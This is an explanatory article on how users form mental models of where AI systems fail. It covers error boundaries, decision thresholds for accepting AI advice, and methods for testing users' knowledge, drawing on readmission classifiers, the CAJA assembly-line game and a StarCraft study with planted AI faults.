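# Users' mental models of where AI systems fail, and whether explanations improve them

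## What is an AI's error boundary, and why should a user know it?

A user's mental model of an AI system's errors is what they believe about which inputs the system will get right and which it will get wrong. It matters when a person makes the final decision on the system's advice, as when a doctor reads a risk score or a programmer reviews code that a language model wrote. No such system is always right, and few users can check every answer, so they need some idea of where the system fails to decide which answers to accept unchecked.

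### A doctor and a readmission classifier

A doctor discharging a patient with heart failure has to decide whether to offer extra care, which can prevent some readmissions but costs too much to give everyone. *Data-Driven Decisions for Reducing Readmissions for Heart Failure* (Bayati, Braverman and colleagues, 2014) describes a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, for making this decision. It was trained on the records of 793 hospital visits and estimates each new patient's risk r of readmission within 30 days. A readmission cost $13,679 on average, so a care programme that costs $1,300 and prevents 35 percent of readmissions pays for itself when r × 0.35 × 13,679 exceeds 1,300, or when r is above about 0.27. The classifier can recommend for or against the programme depending on whether a patient's risk is above that threshold.

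The line at 0.27 is a decision boundary, which divides patients by the answer they get, whereas the error boundary divides them by whether that answer is correct. Suppose the classifier advises against the programme for two patients, and one stays well while the other is back in hospital after twelve days. Both got the same answer, so they are on the same side of the decision boundary, but they are on opposite sides of the error boundary because the answer was wrong for the second patient.

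Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used a readmission classifier as their example when they gave the idea a formal definition. If x is an input, here a patient's record, and h(x) is the model's output for it, the error boundary is a function

f : (x, h(x)) → {T, F}

with the value T where the output is the correct action for that input and F where it is not. The user's mental model of errors is a guess at f. In its simplest form it is a function m : x′ → {T, F}, where x′ stands for the features of the input that the user can see. A fuller version would give a probability instead of a yes or no, and would take the system's answer and its stated confidence into account.

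The difference between x and x′ is easy to overlook. The doctor may know that a patient does not take the prescribed pills, which the record omits, while the classifier may have trends in laboratory results that the doctor never looks at. Errors that follow a simple rule in the classifier's data can therefore look random to the doctor. Errors that look random in the classifier's data can also follow a pattern that the doctor recognizes. Given one patient who would return to hospital and one who would not, the classifier of Bayati and colleagues gave the higher risk to the patient who would return 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The figure rose to 71 percent when they left out patients who had returned to a different hospital. A doctor who knows that a patient usually goes elsewhere might therefore have a reason to doubt a low score.

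Knowing where a system errs is also different from knowing how it works. A doctor could learn that this classifier uses 253 variables, that few recent emergency visits lower the predicted risk and that a low lymphocyte percentage raises it, and still not know which patients it fails on. Someone who knows more about how a system works can even know less about where it errs. In an experiment in *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026), people who had learned how a writing assistant works left more grammatical errors in their letters than people who had learned only how to use it.

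Developers often hope explanations will close the gap between a user's mental model and the system's error boundary, f. A local explanation accounts for one output, for example by listing the laboratory results that raised a patient's score, while a global summary describes how a model behaves over all its inputs. Neither necessarily describes f, and Bansal and colleagues warned that an explanation may describe how a system works without showing when it will fail.

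### When to accept the output

A short calculation shows why the doctor should care about f. Let p be the chance, as the doctor sees it, that the output for this patient is correct. Accepting a correct output brings a gain g, and accepting a wrong one brings a loss l. Setting the output aside and working the case out unaided counts as zero. On average, accepting is then worth p·g − (1 − p)·l, and this is above zero exactly when

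p > l / (g + l).

Bansal and colleagues built a game on this pattern. A player earns 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, loses 16 cents for accepting a wrong one and gets nothing for overriding either. Accepting makes money on average only if the recommendation is more than 16/20, or 80 percent, likely to be right, so a player should override one they think is 75 percent likely to be right.

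Medicine had the same formula much earlier, for choosing between treating a patient and waiting. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates Pauker and Kassirer's classic rule that a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who is ill and H is the net harm of treating someone who is not. Multiplying top and bottom by H gives H/(H + B), which is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss.

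Overriding is seldom worth exactly zero, since it takes effort and the doctor makes mistakes too. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, include both factors in the rule. They set the reward for a correct decision at 1, the penalty for a wrong one at β, the effort of solving the case oneself at λ and the user's own accuracy at a. The user should then accept when p is at least a − λ/(1 + β). If the penalty is four times the reward and the effort is worth half a reward, a doctor who is right 90 percent of the time should accept from 0.9 − 0.5/5 = 0.80 upward, as before. A junior colleague who is right 70 percent of the time should accept from 0.60. The junior colleague should therefore accept an output with a 70 percent chance of being right that the first doctor should reject. The formula assumes that a user is equally accurate on every case,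 which no doctor is, so in practice people also need some sense of their own weak spots.

### What a wrong mental model costs

Suppose, as in an example from Bansal and colleagues, that the classifier is always wrong for young patients with low blood pressure and always right for everyone else. Of 100 patients, 20 belong to that group. As in the game, the doctor gains 4 points for accepting a correct output, loses 16 for accepting a wrong one, and gets 0 for overriding. The doctor's total depends entirely on where the doctor believes the classifier errs.

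| The doctor believes that the classifier ... | Outputs accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|
| is always right | 80 right, 20 wrong | 0 |
| is never worth using | none | 0 |
| errs for young patients with low blood pressure (true) | 80 right | 320 |
| errs for all young patients (10 patients too many) | 70 right | 280 |
| errs only for young women with low blood pressure (10 patients too few) | 80 right, 10 wrong | 160 |

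A mistaken mental model can lead a doctor to reject correct outputs or accept wrong ones. The doctor who distrusts all young patients' scores rejects ten correct outputs and forgoes 40 points. The doctor whose rule is too narrow accepts ten errors and ends up 160 points short. With these stakes, it is much better to distrust too many outputs than too few, but the opposite would be true if the penalty were small and the reward large. The first row also shows that a doctor who knows only that the classifier is right for 80 percent of patients gains nothing.

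A second classifier is also right for 80 patients in 100, but its errors fall evenly over every group the doctor can tell apart. The chance of a correct output is 0.80 for each patient, exactly at the threshold, so no strategy earns more than zero on average. The first classifier, with the same accuracy, earns 320 points for a user who knows its error boundary. Even a classifier that is right 90 percent of the time would earn only 90 × 4 − 10 × 16 = 200 points if its errors were spread evenly. Bansal and colleagues saw this effect in their game, where players did better with some systems than with others of equal accuracy.

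If that is so, developers might do better to sacrifice some accuracy deliberately. Bansal and colleagues (2020) tried this by training classifiers on the expected payoff of user and system together. On an artificial dataset, a simple classifier's accuracy fell from 86 percent to 69 percent, while the expected payoff rose from 0.52 to roughly 0.6. The evidence from real data is weaker. On records of credit, recidivism and hospital mortality, the expected payoff mostly rose a little, but the payoff calculated from actual right and wrong decisions fell. The users were also simulated and relied on the classifier's confidence score, so the result supports the principle more than any particular way of building such systems.

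### Appropriate reliance

Researchers often define appropriate reliance on an AI system as accepting its output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting a correct one is under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, ten of which used this definition. Another ten looked at cases where the person's first answer differed from the system's, because agreeing with a correct output shows little about reliance if the person already had the same answer.

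A weakness of the definition is that it judges decisions by their outcomes. A doctor who accepts outputs that are each 95 percent likely to be right will be wrong about once in twenty times, and the definition counts each of these errors as over-reliance even though the doctor could not have chosen better. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) therefore separates outcome-graded reliance from strategy-graded reliance, which is judged by whether accepting was the better bet at the time.

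Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point to a contradiction. When a person advised by an AI does worse than the AI alone, it seems that the person should have relied on it more. Yet researchers often find that most of the loss in such results came from accepting wrong outputs, which the usual definition counts as over-reliance. To resolve this, Guo and colleagues split the loss in two. They first measure how often a person follows the AI when the two disagree. Then they calculate the score of a perfectly rational person who follows it equally often but picks the best occasions. The gap between that score and the best attainable score is the loss from relying too much or too little overall. The gap between that score and the person's actual score is discrimination loss, which comes from failing to distinguish cases where the AI is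 more likely to be right from those where the person is. A poor mental model of the AI's errors shows up as discrimination loss, and advising people to trust the system more or less does not fix it.

### When a user can do without one

A person who asks for a word that fits a crossword, or for the root of an equation, can check the answer in seconds and doesn't need to know where the system tends to fail. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) describes checking as taking more effort the deeper it goes, with obvious errors found early and the rest requiring independent recomputation or an expert's opinion. The usefulness of a mental model of errors depends on how sharply that effort increases. Fok argues that most tasks don't allow easy verification, and the readmission case is clearly one of them, since the doctor learns the right answer a month too late.

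The reliance rule implies another exception, because a belief about errors is useful only if it changes whether the user accepts some answer. When a mistake does no more harm than a correct answer does good, the threshold for accepting an answer is at most a 0.50 chance that it is correct. If the system is right at least 60 percent of the time in every group of cases the user can distinguish, the user should accept all its answers, and knowing where it is weakest would not change any decision.

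A system might also report its chance of being right in each case. If that number were accurate, the user would only need to compare it with the threshold. But models sometimes report high confidence in wrong answers, and Bansal and colleagues cite research showing that people find probabilities hard to interpret. A confidence score therefore reduces the user's need to know where the system fails, but doesn't remove it.

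### The idea before 2019

The idea that people think with small internal models of the world is older than AI. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022) traces it to the psychologist Kenneth Craik in 1943, and credits Philip Johnson-Laird with making it a theory in the early 1980s. Donald Norman applied it to everyday machines in a 1983 chapter, *Some Observations on Mental Models*, which distinguished a system from the designer's account of it and from the user's own model. Norman thought a user's model should help the user predict what the system will do. He watched people use pocket calculators and found their understanding "surprisingly meager". They pressed the clear button several times, even on machines that didn't need it, because using one crude rule for every calculator spared them from remembering the differences. Their mental model was too general, but it was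 sensible because an extra press takes almost no effort.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed research on why people rely on automatic systems when they should not and refuse to use them when they should. Earlier writers had named these failures misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, for example, relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground, while operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See defined trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and argued that trust should match what the automation can do. Trust should also be specific, varying with the system's strengths and weaknesses across functions and situations.

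Two findings in Lee and See's review come close to the later idea of an error boundary. A small fault with unpredictable effects damaged operators' trust more than a large but constant one, and people kept relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. Lee and See suggested that a simpler, less capable system might sometimes serve people better than a more capable one they cannot understand. They considered trust in a controller or one of its modes, while Bansal and colleagues considered trust on each input, which made it possible to compare a user's beliefs with the system's actual errors and count the mismatches.

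## How can one test whether a user knows where an AI fails?

To test a user's mental model of an AI's errors, a researcher has to compare what the user believes about those errors with the errors the AI makes. The researcher can find the AI's errors by checking its outputs against known answers, but measuring the user's beliefs is harder. Researchers have asked people to predict the AI's errors or outputs, describe its weaknesses, bid money for its help, and work with it on a task. These methods can rank the same people differently because each result also depends on something other than knowledge of where the AI fails.

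### Predicting errors

The most direct test is error prediction, in which a person looks at an input and predicts whether the AI will get it right. Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) used it in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* with a system that answers questions about images. Each participant saw 100 images with the same question, such as what colour the umbrella is. On the first 50, some participants learned after each prediction whether the system had been right. The last 50 were the test and came without feedback, so remembering individual images from the first 50 didn't help.

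Participants did not see the system's answer before predicting. If they had, someone looking at a red umbrella could have scored well just by noticing that the answer was "blue", without knowing where the system tends to fail. Hiding the answer suits a user who is deciding whether to consult the AI at all. A test for a doctor who already has a risk score on the screen should show the score, but it will then measure medical skill as well as knowledge of the classifier.

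A user can also score high by knowing only how often the AI is right. Always predicting success would have scored 58 percent in this experiment, and participants with no experience of the system scored slightly higher, at 63 percent. The problem gets worse as AI becomes more accurate. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 items. User A always predicts that it will be right. User B recognizes 15 of the 20 errors but also flags 15 of the 80 correct outputs as errors. Both users score 80 percent, even though User A recognizes none of the errors.

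| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors recognized | 0 of 20 (0%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Correct outputs recognized | 80 of 80 (100%) | 65 of 80 (81%) |
| Accuracy of predictions | 80% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 78% |

Both users predict correctly 80 times, but only User B knows anything about where the errors are. Balanced accuracy, the average of the percentages in the first two rows, shows this difference. User A scores 50 percent, the same as someone tossing a coin.

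The value of B's knowledge depends on the stakes. Under the earlier stakes, accepting a correct output gains 4 points and accepting a wrong one loses 16. A ends with 0 points, while B accepts 65 correct and 5 wrong outputs and ends with 65 × 4 − 5 × 16 = 180. If accepting a wrong output lost only 4 points, both would end with 240. The two percentages are therefore worth reporting separately, since a user who misses errors and a user who rejects good outputs can have the same balanced accuracy.

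In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) used a coarser version of the test. Their participants answered sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities or mathematics, and after each set estimated how many the AI had got right. Such estimates can show whether people know that an AI is weak in mathematics, but not whether they know which mathematics questions it fails on, because someone who correctly estimates nine out of 12 may be wrong about which three it missed.

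### Predicting outputs

Other studies ask people to predict what the AI will answer, rather than whether the answer will be right. Researchers call an AI simulatable if people can predict its outputs, but the word originally had a stricter meaning. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) used it for a model simple enough that a person could take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed two simulation tasks for experiments with people, one forward and one counterfactual.

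In forward simulation, a person predicts a model's output for a given input. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used this method to test whether explanations help people make these predictions. Participants first studied 16 examples with the right answers and the model's outputs, then predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs without looking back at the examples. They then studied the same examples with explanations added, and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. The improvement between rounds measures the effect of the explanations, although some of it could come from seeing the examples twice. Some participants also found it hard to remember what they had learned, so a low score may reflect poor memory.

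In counterfactual simulation, a person knows the AI's output for one input and considers a changed version of that input. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) describes a form in which users change an attribute themselves and try to make the AI give a different answer. Hase and Bansal made the changes for participants and asked them to predict the new output. For example, their model had classed the film review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. Participants had to say whether the model would still class the review as positive if it read "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". The model did, but the changed sentence is unnatural, and success with such inputs may not carry over to real ones.

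The result can also depend on how much a person is willing to infer from an explanation. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), annotators disagreed about whether an explanation based on comparing lifespans was enough to predict the model's answer to whether turtles can outlive sharks. Some thought it was not, because it gave neither animal's lifespan. The researchers resolved this by asking whether the explanation logically implied an answer and leaving out the questions where it did not.

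Neither kind of simulation directly tests whether a person knows where the AI fails. If an AI is 80 percent accurate, someone who knows every right answer and always predicts that the AI will give it will be right 80 percent of the time. Like user A, this person knows nothing about the AI's errors. Conversely, a doctor could predict every output of the readmission classifier without knowing which ones are wrong.

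A person who predicts an AI's output can tell whether it will be wrong only if they also know the right answer. The image system in Chandrasekaran and colleagues' study often answered "no" to the question "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed. A participant who had noticed this and could see rain in the picture could predict both the output and the error.

Hase and Bansal dealt with the problem by choosing inputs so that the model was right on half of them. On a task with two possible answers, a person who predicts the correct answer every time then scores 50 percent, the same as guessing. But this makes errors much more common in the test than in ordinary use, so Hase and Bansal first checked that participants understood how they had chosen the inputs.

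People can also get better at predicting an AI's outputs by learning about the task instead of the AI. Hong and Roth (2026) tested this in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, using a language model in place of the human participant. When the model was shown one AI's step-by-step reasoning, the share of that AI's answers it predicted exactly rose by 24 percentage points. The share for other AIs' answers rose by 18 points on average, so most of the benefit did not depend on which AI had produced the reasoning.

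### Explanations that give away the answer

A researcher might show people a patient's record with an explanation of the classifier's output, and ask them what the output was. If the explanation includes the patient's predicted risk, they only have to read it. This problem, called leakage, can make an explanation seem to improve understanding when it has only revealed the answer. LIME, a widely used method that lists the features behind an output and their weights, normally also displays the predicted probability. Hase and Bansal pointed to three earlier studies, including one by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, that tested people on the same inputs the explanations covered.

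The remedy is to test people on inputs whose explanations they haven't seen. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, participants saw explanations only for examples that were separate from the test inputs. In their counterfactual test, participants saw explanations for the original inputs but not for the changed ones. Participants then have to apply what they learned from the explanations to a new case, as a user would.

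Researchers who test an explanation on the same output it explains can at least correct for leakage, which occurs when the explanation gives away the answer. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a question about what may happen to marathon runners who push themselves too hard. The explanation says they are "likely to be exhausted", and one of the answer choices is "exhaustion". Such leakage is common. The paper estimates that explanations written by people gave away the answer about 85 percent of the time in one dataset and 97 percent in another.

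To correct for this leakage, they first measure how much an explanation improves an observer's predictions over seeing the input alone. They then average the improvement separately for explanations that give away the output by themselves and for those that do not, and take the mean of the two averages. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak the output and improve prediction by 30 points, while the other ten make it worse by 10 points. The plain average is an improvement of 26 points, but the adjusted score is (30 − 10)/2 = 10. The drawback is that the ten non-leaking explanations count for as much as the other 90, so a single changed prediction among them moves the score by 5 points.

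### Describing errors in words

A researcher can also ask users to write down where they think the AI fails, and score their descriptions against the conditions under which it actually fails. This is easiest if the researcher planted the errors. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study in which AIs with built-in faults played a battle game. One of them stopped attacking and walked towards the enemy whenever there was an enemy in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of marines. A user who wrote that the AI fails when there is an enemy in the bottom left would have found only one of the two conditions, so their rule would be too broad.

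Most AIs have no such rule to compare with, so the researcher has to apply the user's description to a set of marked outputs and count how many errors it covers and how many correct outputs it wrongly includes. If a user writes only that the AI fails on "hard questions", two coders may well disagree about which inputs count as hard. Written descriptions can also understate or overstate what a user knows, since people may avoid errors they cannot put into words, or state a rule correctly and then fail to recognize the cases it applies to.

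Asking for a short reason with each prediction also shows whether participants understood the test. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) asked people whether they would use an AI to answer various questions, and why. In a pilot with six people recruited online, some gave reasons showing that they had assumed they could also use other resources. Someone who would rather look up the answer might decline to use the AI without expecting it to fail. The researchers rewrote the instructions but still believed that only two of the six had understood the task, and they eventually recruited people they knew.

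### Bidding to use the AI

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) used payments to measure people's beliefs about an AI tool. Their 577 participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and earned 10 cents each time they correctly predicted whether it would succeed. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it produced the right one. The experimenters drew a random price for each diagram, and participants who had bid at least that much got to use the tool at that price rather than at their bid.

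Under these rules, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them. A participant who thinks the tool has a 60 percent chance of success should bid 30 cents. If they bid more, they could pay 35 cents for something worth 30, and if they bid less, they could miss an offer at 25.

Participants bid 27 cents on average after seeing the tool make one error in ten attempts, 24 cents after three errors, and 21 cents after five. These bids correspond to success probabilities of 54, 48 and 42 percent, although the tool had just succeeded 90, 70 and 50 percent of the time. The low bids don't prove that participants misjudged the tool, because they had to write its instructions themselves and may have doubted their own ability. Cautious people also bid less on any gamble.

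Beliefs can also change without affecting bids. Errors on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones, but they did lower participants' opinion of AI's usefulness more. An average bid measures overall confidence in the AI, so to test whether people know where it fails, a researcher would have to check whether they bid more for diagrams it can produce than for those it cannot.

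### Team performance

The most common test measures the accuracy of the final decisions people make with an AI's advice, not their beliefs about the AI. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, and 16 used this measure. The AI is meant to help people make accurate decisions, but their accuracy also depends on how well they do when they reject the advice.

User B, from the earlier example, accepts 70 outputs, of which 65 are right, and solves the other 30 cases alone. If B gets 27 of those right, the team makes 92 correct decisions, compared with 80 for user A, who accepts everything. If B is bad at the task and gets only nine right, the team makes 74, and B appears to understand the AI less well than A. B has to solve half of the 30 cases to match A. A person can therefore be right to distrust the AI and still fail the task. For this reason, Stringham and colleagues proposed measuring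 teaching by how well users predict the AI's errors. They found a benefit from teaching, while an earlier study of team accuracy had found none.

Unlike the other tests, team performance captures what people do with their knowledge. In the battle game, players who understood the AI's fault could use their own units to draw enemies out of the bottom left quadrant, so that the fault never occurred. An error prediction test would show that these players had found the fault, but not that they could work around it.

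### Why feeling informed is not enough

Asking people how well they understand an AI is much simpler than testing them, but they can feel that they understand it much better without getting much better at predicting it. Most researchers do ask for impressions of this kind. Raees and Papangelis found ratings of trust, confidence, understanding or similar impressions in 20 of the 22 experiments. In a second paper, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), Hong and Roth asked 28 people to predict a language model's answers to yes-or-no questions, rather than give their own. When participants also saw the model's explanation of an earlier answer, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61 to 63 percent.

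Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its output. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in how accurately participants predicted the system's output. Ratings may therefore be weakly linked to accuracy, but they could not be used to identify which explanations helped.

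Experts can also read too much into explanations. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried their own experiment, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that were not there.

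## What makes a pattern of errors easy or hard to learn?

The payoffs used as an example so far come from a game that Bansal and colleagues built to find out which error boundaries people can learn from experience. The game runs on a platform called CAJA and is set on an assembly line. Boxes come past one at a time, and the player labels each one as defective or not. An AI called Marvin recommends a label. The player can accept it, which earns 4 cents if the label is right and loses 16 if it is wrong, or press a "compute" button, which always gives the right label but earns nothing.

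The game decides at random which boxes are defective, so players cannot get better at spotting defects and can only learn where Marvin fails. Marvin's errors follow a rule about features the player can see, such as colour, shape and size. For one player, Marvin might fail on every red square box. A player who works this out can accept all other recommendations and compute the labels of the red squares. *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (Bansal, 2021), a dissertation, describes the same game. Its players labelled 100 boxes and knew beforehand that Marvin was right 80 percent of the time.

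The compute button makes every player equally good at the task, which removes one of the main problems with using team performance as a test. Bansal also checked that scores reflected what players knew. Players in a longer version of the game reported when they thought Marvin was wrong, and the researchers compared these reports with the true rule without looking at the scores. Players who had the rule right scored highest, followed by those who had part of it, then those who were wrong or unsure.

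The researchers hired 25 players for each version of the game through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who were just clicking through, leaving about 19 players per version.

### Short rules and narrow rules

Bansal and colleagues call an error boundary parsimonious if it can be described simply. In the game, they measured parsimony by writing Marvin's rule in logic. A literal is a single condition, such as "red". A conjunction joins literals with "and", and a longer rule can join several conjunctions with "or". "Red and square" is one conjunction with two literals, while "red and square, or small and circular" is two conjunctions with two literals each. Because some features may be easier to notice than others, players in the same group had rules of the same form about different features, such as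 blue circles instead of red squares.

Players scored higher when the rule had one conjunction than when it had two. One likely reason is that a player who has found half of a rule has trouble seeing that there is another half. Suppose Marvin makes 20 errors in 100 boxes, ten on red squares and ten on small circles. To a player who has found only the red squares, Marvin's ten errors on the other 90 boxes will look random, even though the rule predicts them exactly.

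The researchers also varied the number of features the player can see, which they call dimensionality, from two to seven. Scores generally fell as the number grew. If each feature has two possible values, the number of possible two-literal conjunctions rises from 12 with three features to 84 with seven. Seven features also allow 128 different boxes, more than can appear in a game of 100 rounds, so players can't rely on remembering which boxes Marvin got wrong.

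More surprisingly, a longer rule could help. When Bansal and colleagues kept to one conjunction and raised the number of literals from two towards six, scores rose for any given number of features. They explain that the errors became more specific. With six features, "red and square" describes 16 different boxes, but a rule that names all six features describes only one. If Marvin still errs on 20 of every 100 boxes, all 20 are the same box, which the player can remember. This explanation depends on the error rate staying the same. If longer rules also made errors rarer, scores would rise just because Marvin was right more often.

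Psychologists had been studying how people learn such rules for decades. In *Learning and Memorization of Classifications* (1961), Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins asked people to sort eight objects with three two-valued features into two groups of four. People learned fastest when one feature determined the group, for instance when all the black objects belonged together. They took longer when they had to combine two features, as when black triangles and white squares formed one group. They took longest when neither single features nor pairs helped, so they had to memorize the objects. Jacob Feldman tested many more categories in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in Human Concept Learning* (2000) and found that difficulty grew with the number of literals in the shortest formula for the category. The shortest formulas for the three sortings above have 1, 4 and 10 literals.

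The result for conjunctions fits this older research well, since "red and square, or small and circular" needs four literals and "red and square" needs only two. The result for longer conjunctions seems to contradict it, but Shepard and his colleagues kept both groups the same size, while each literal added to one of Marvin's conjunctions halves the number of different boxes it describes. The length of a rule therefore doesn't alone determine how hard it is to learn. A narrow failure that comes up often may be easier to learn than a broad one with a shorter description, but most users will never see a narrow failure that comes up once a year.

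### Errors that only partly follow a rule

In the games described so far, Marvin failed on every box that fitted the rule and on no others. Real systems' errors rarely follow a rule so exactly, and Bansal and colleagues give three reasons. A developer may choose a simpler model that gets some borderline cases wrong. The system may use information that the user doesn't have. The outcome may also depend partly on chance, or on facts that nobody recorded.

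To imitate such errors, the researchers varied two probabilities. P(err | f) is the chance that Marvin errs on a box that fits its rule, f, and P(err | not f) is the chance that it errs on any other box. Errors are one-sided if they occur only on boxes that fit the rule, and two-sided if they also occur on other boxes. The payoffs are what a player would earn on average by accepting a recommendation in each of the four versions.

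| P(err \| not f) | P(err \| f) | Accepting when the box does not fit the rule | Accepting when the box fits the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +4 cents | −16 cents |
| 0 | 0.85 | +4 cents | −13 cents |
| 0 | 0.70 | +4 cents | −10 cents |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | +1 cent | −13 cents |

In the last row, for example, accepting when the box does not fit the rule earns an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent. In all four versions, the best strategy is to compute when the box fits the rule and accept otherwise.

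In the three one-sided versions, the share of players who made the best choice rose to 100 percent during the game. In the two-sided version, it barely improved and stayed close to 50 percent. Bansal and colleagues also thought that one-sided noise made Marvin harder to trust. They point out that in the version with a 0.70 error rate, Marvin was right more often, yet fewer than half of the players trusted it. Some of that distrust may have been sensible, because when a box fitted the rule, Marvin was right three times in ten and accepting its recommendation lost 10 cents on average.

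Scores are harder to compare across these versions because the prize changes. Suppose 80 of 100 boxes do not fit the rule. A player who knows the rule perfectly can expect 80 × 4 = 320 cents in any of the one-sided versions, but only 80 cents in the two-sided version. Scores would drop by three quarters even if every player had learned the rule. Bansal therefore divided each score by the score of the optimal policy, so that 160 cents out of a possible 320 counts the same as 40 out of a possible 80. The normalized scores still fell as errors became more random, and they fell much more for two-sided errors.

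The normalized score has its own problems. One wrongly accepted recommendation costs 16 cents, which is 5 percent of the larger prize but 20 percent of the smaller one. Luck also matters much more with two-sided errors, where a player who makes the best choice every time earns 80 cents on average but has roughly a one in twelve chance of finishing with a loss. The score also depends on what counts as optimal. A player who knew which individual recommendations were wrong would earn 284 cents in the two-sided version, and by that standard a player with perfect knowledge of the rule would score only 0.28.

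The share of good choices is better evidence because it does not depend on the size of the prize. Even if a choice counts as good only when it turns out well, a player who knows the rule will choose well in 85 percent of two-sided rounds, far above 50 percent.

Still, players may have noticed the rule and not acted on it. With these payoffs, accepting is worthwhile only if Marvin is right more than 80 percent of the time, and on boxes that do not fit the rule it is right 85 percent of the time. A player who had watched all 80 of those boxes could estimate that rate only with a standard error of about 4 percentage points, nearly as large as the 5-point margin. A cautious player could therefore see that Marvin is terrible on red squares and still compute everything else to avoid losing 16 cents. An error prediction test would have distinguished this player from one who had learned nothing.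 Without one, the experiment shows that two-sided errors made Marvin hard to use at these stakes, but not how much of the difficulty came from finding the rule.

### How far the results reach

Discarding the lowest scorers makes learning look easier than it was. Suppose that 5 of 25 players do not try, 10 try but fail to learn a hard rule, and 10 learn it. Discarding the six lowest scorers removes the five who did not try but only one who tried and failed, so the share of players who learned the rule rises from 40 to 53 percent. If everyone who tried had learned the rule, the share would have risen from 80 to 100 percent. The 100 percent figure for one-sided errors therefore describes only the highest-scoring three quarters of the players.

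The groups were also small, and Bansal and colleagues report no statistical tests of the differences between them. The order of the conditions is more trustworthy than the exact scores, especially where several conditions follow a trend, as they do for the number of visible features.

A more serious limitation is that players see a short list of features and can be fairly sure that Marvin's errors depend on some of them. A doctor using a readmission classifier with 253 variables first has to guess which ones might matter, and someone asking a language model a question has no list of features at all. Unlike the doctor, players also learn the result of each decision immediately. The researchers chose rules made of "and" and "or" to vary complexity precisely, not because real systems fail that way.

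These advantages make people's failures to learn in the game more informative than their successes. If people struggle with a second conjunction when they can see every relevant feature and get immediate feedback, they will probably struggle at least as much in a hospital. Their success in learning "red and square" within 100 rounds is much weaker evidence that a doctor can learn an equally short rule about patients.

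*Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a paper in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's annual meeting, notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors.

### Planted faults in a game people already knew

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* reports a study closer to ordinary use, in which players had to work with faulty AIs. It was part of an explainable AI programme run by DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency. The participants had spent 50 to 100 hours playing the strategy game StarCraft 2. In a small custom version, they defended a base with two groups of five marines against three attackers, and could hand one group to an AI. The researchers planted faults that made the AI perform badly in about a third of the attacks, so that players had good reason to learn when to use it.

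One of these faults occurred whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of marines. In the terms of the assembly-line game, this is a single conjunction of two literals, as simple as "red and square". Yet the researchers found no evidence that players' mental models or results with the AI improved significantly until the players received explanations.

A rule's parsimony depends heavily on the vocabulary used to write it. "An odd number of marines" is one literal for someone who already thinks in odd and even numbers. For someone who only counts marines, the same rule takes five conjunctions: "one, or three, or five, or seven, or nine". Few players would think of checking for odd numbers in the middle of a battle. An enemy's position is easier to notice, but it changes constantly, as do the marines' health and many other things that could plausibly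 explain a failure.

Players also arrived with beliefs about how game AIs behave. Makers of commercial games try to make their AIs perform well or as expected in nearly every situation, so after a few bad failures some participants decided that the "AI is terrible" and were reluctant to use it. Others described it as a person would be described, saying it was "scared of the big enemies". Some understood correct explanations but rejected them because no human would fail that way. The assembly-line game avoids this problem because people have no expectations about whether an AI should find red squares difficult.

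After the explanations, players had a better sense of when the AI would do well and got better results with it. The explanations came with replays of the battles and showed which factors had led to each of the AI's actions. Experimenters also guided players through the explanations, had players read them aloud, and showed contrasting examples of good and bad performance. It is hard to tell which of these helped. The players had also had more practice by then, which could account for some of the improvement.

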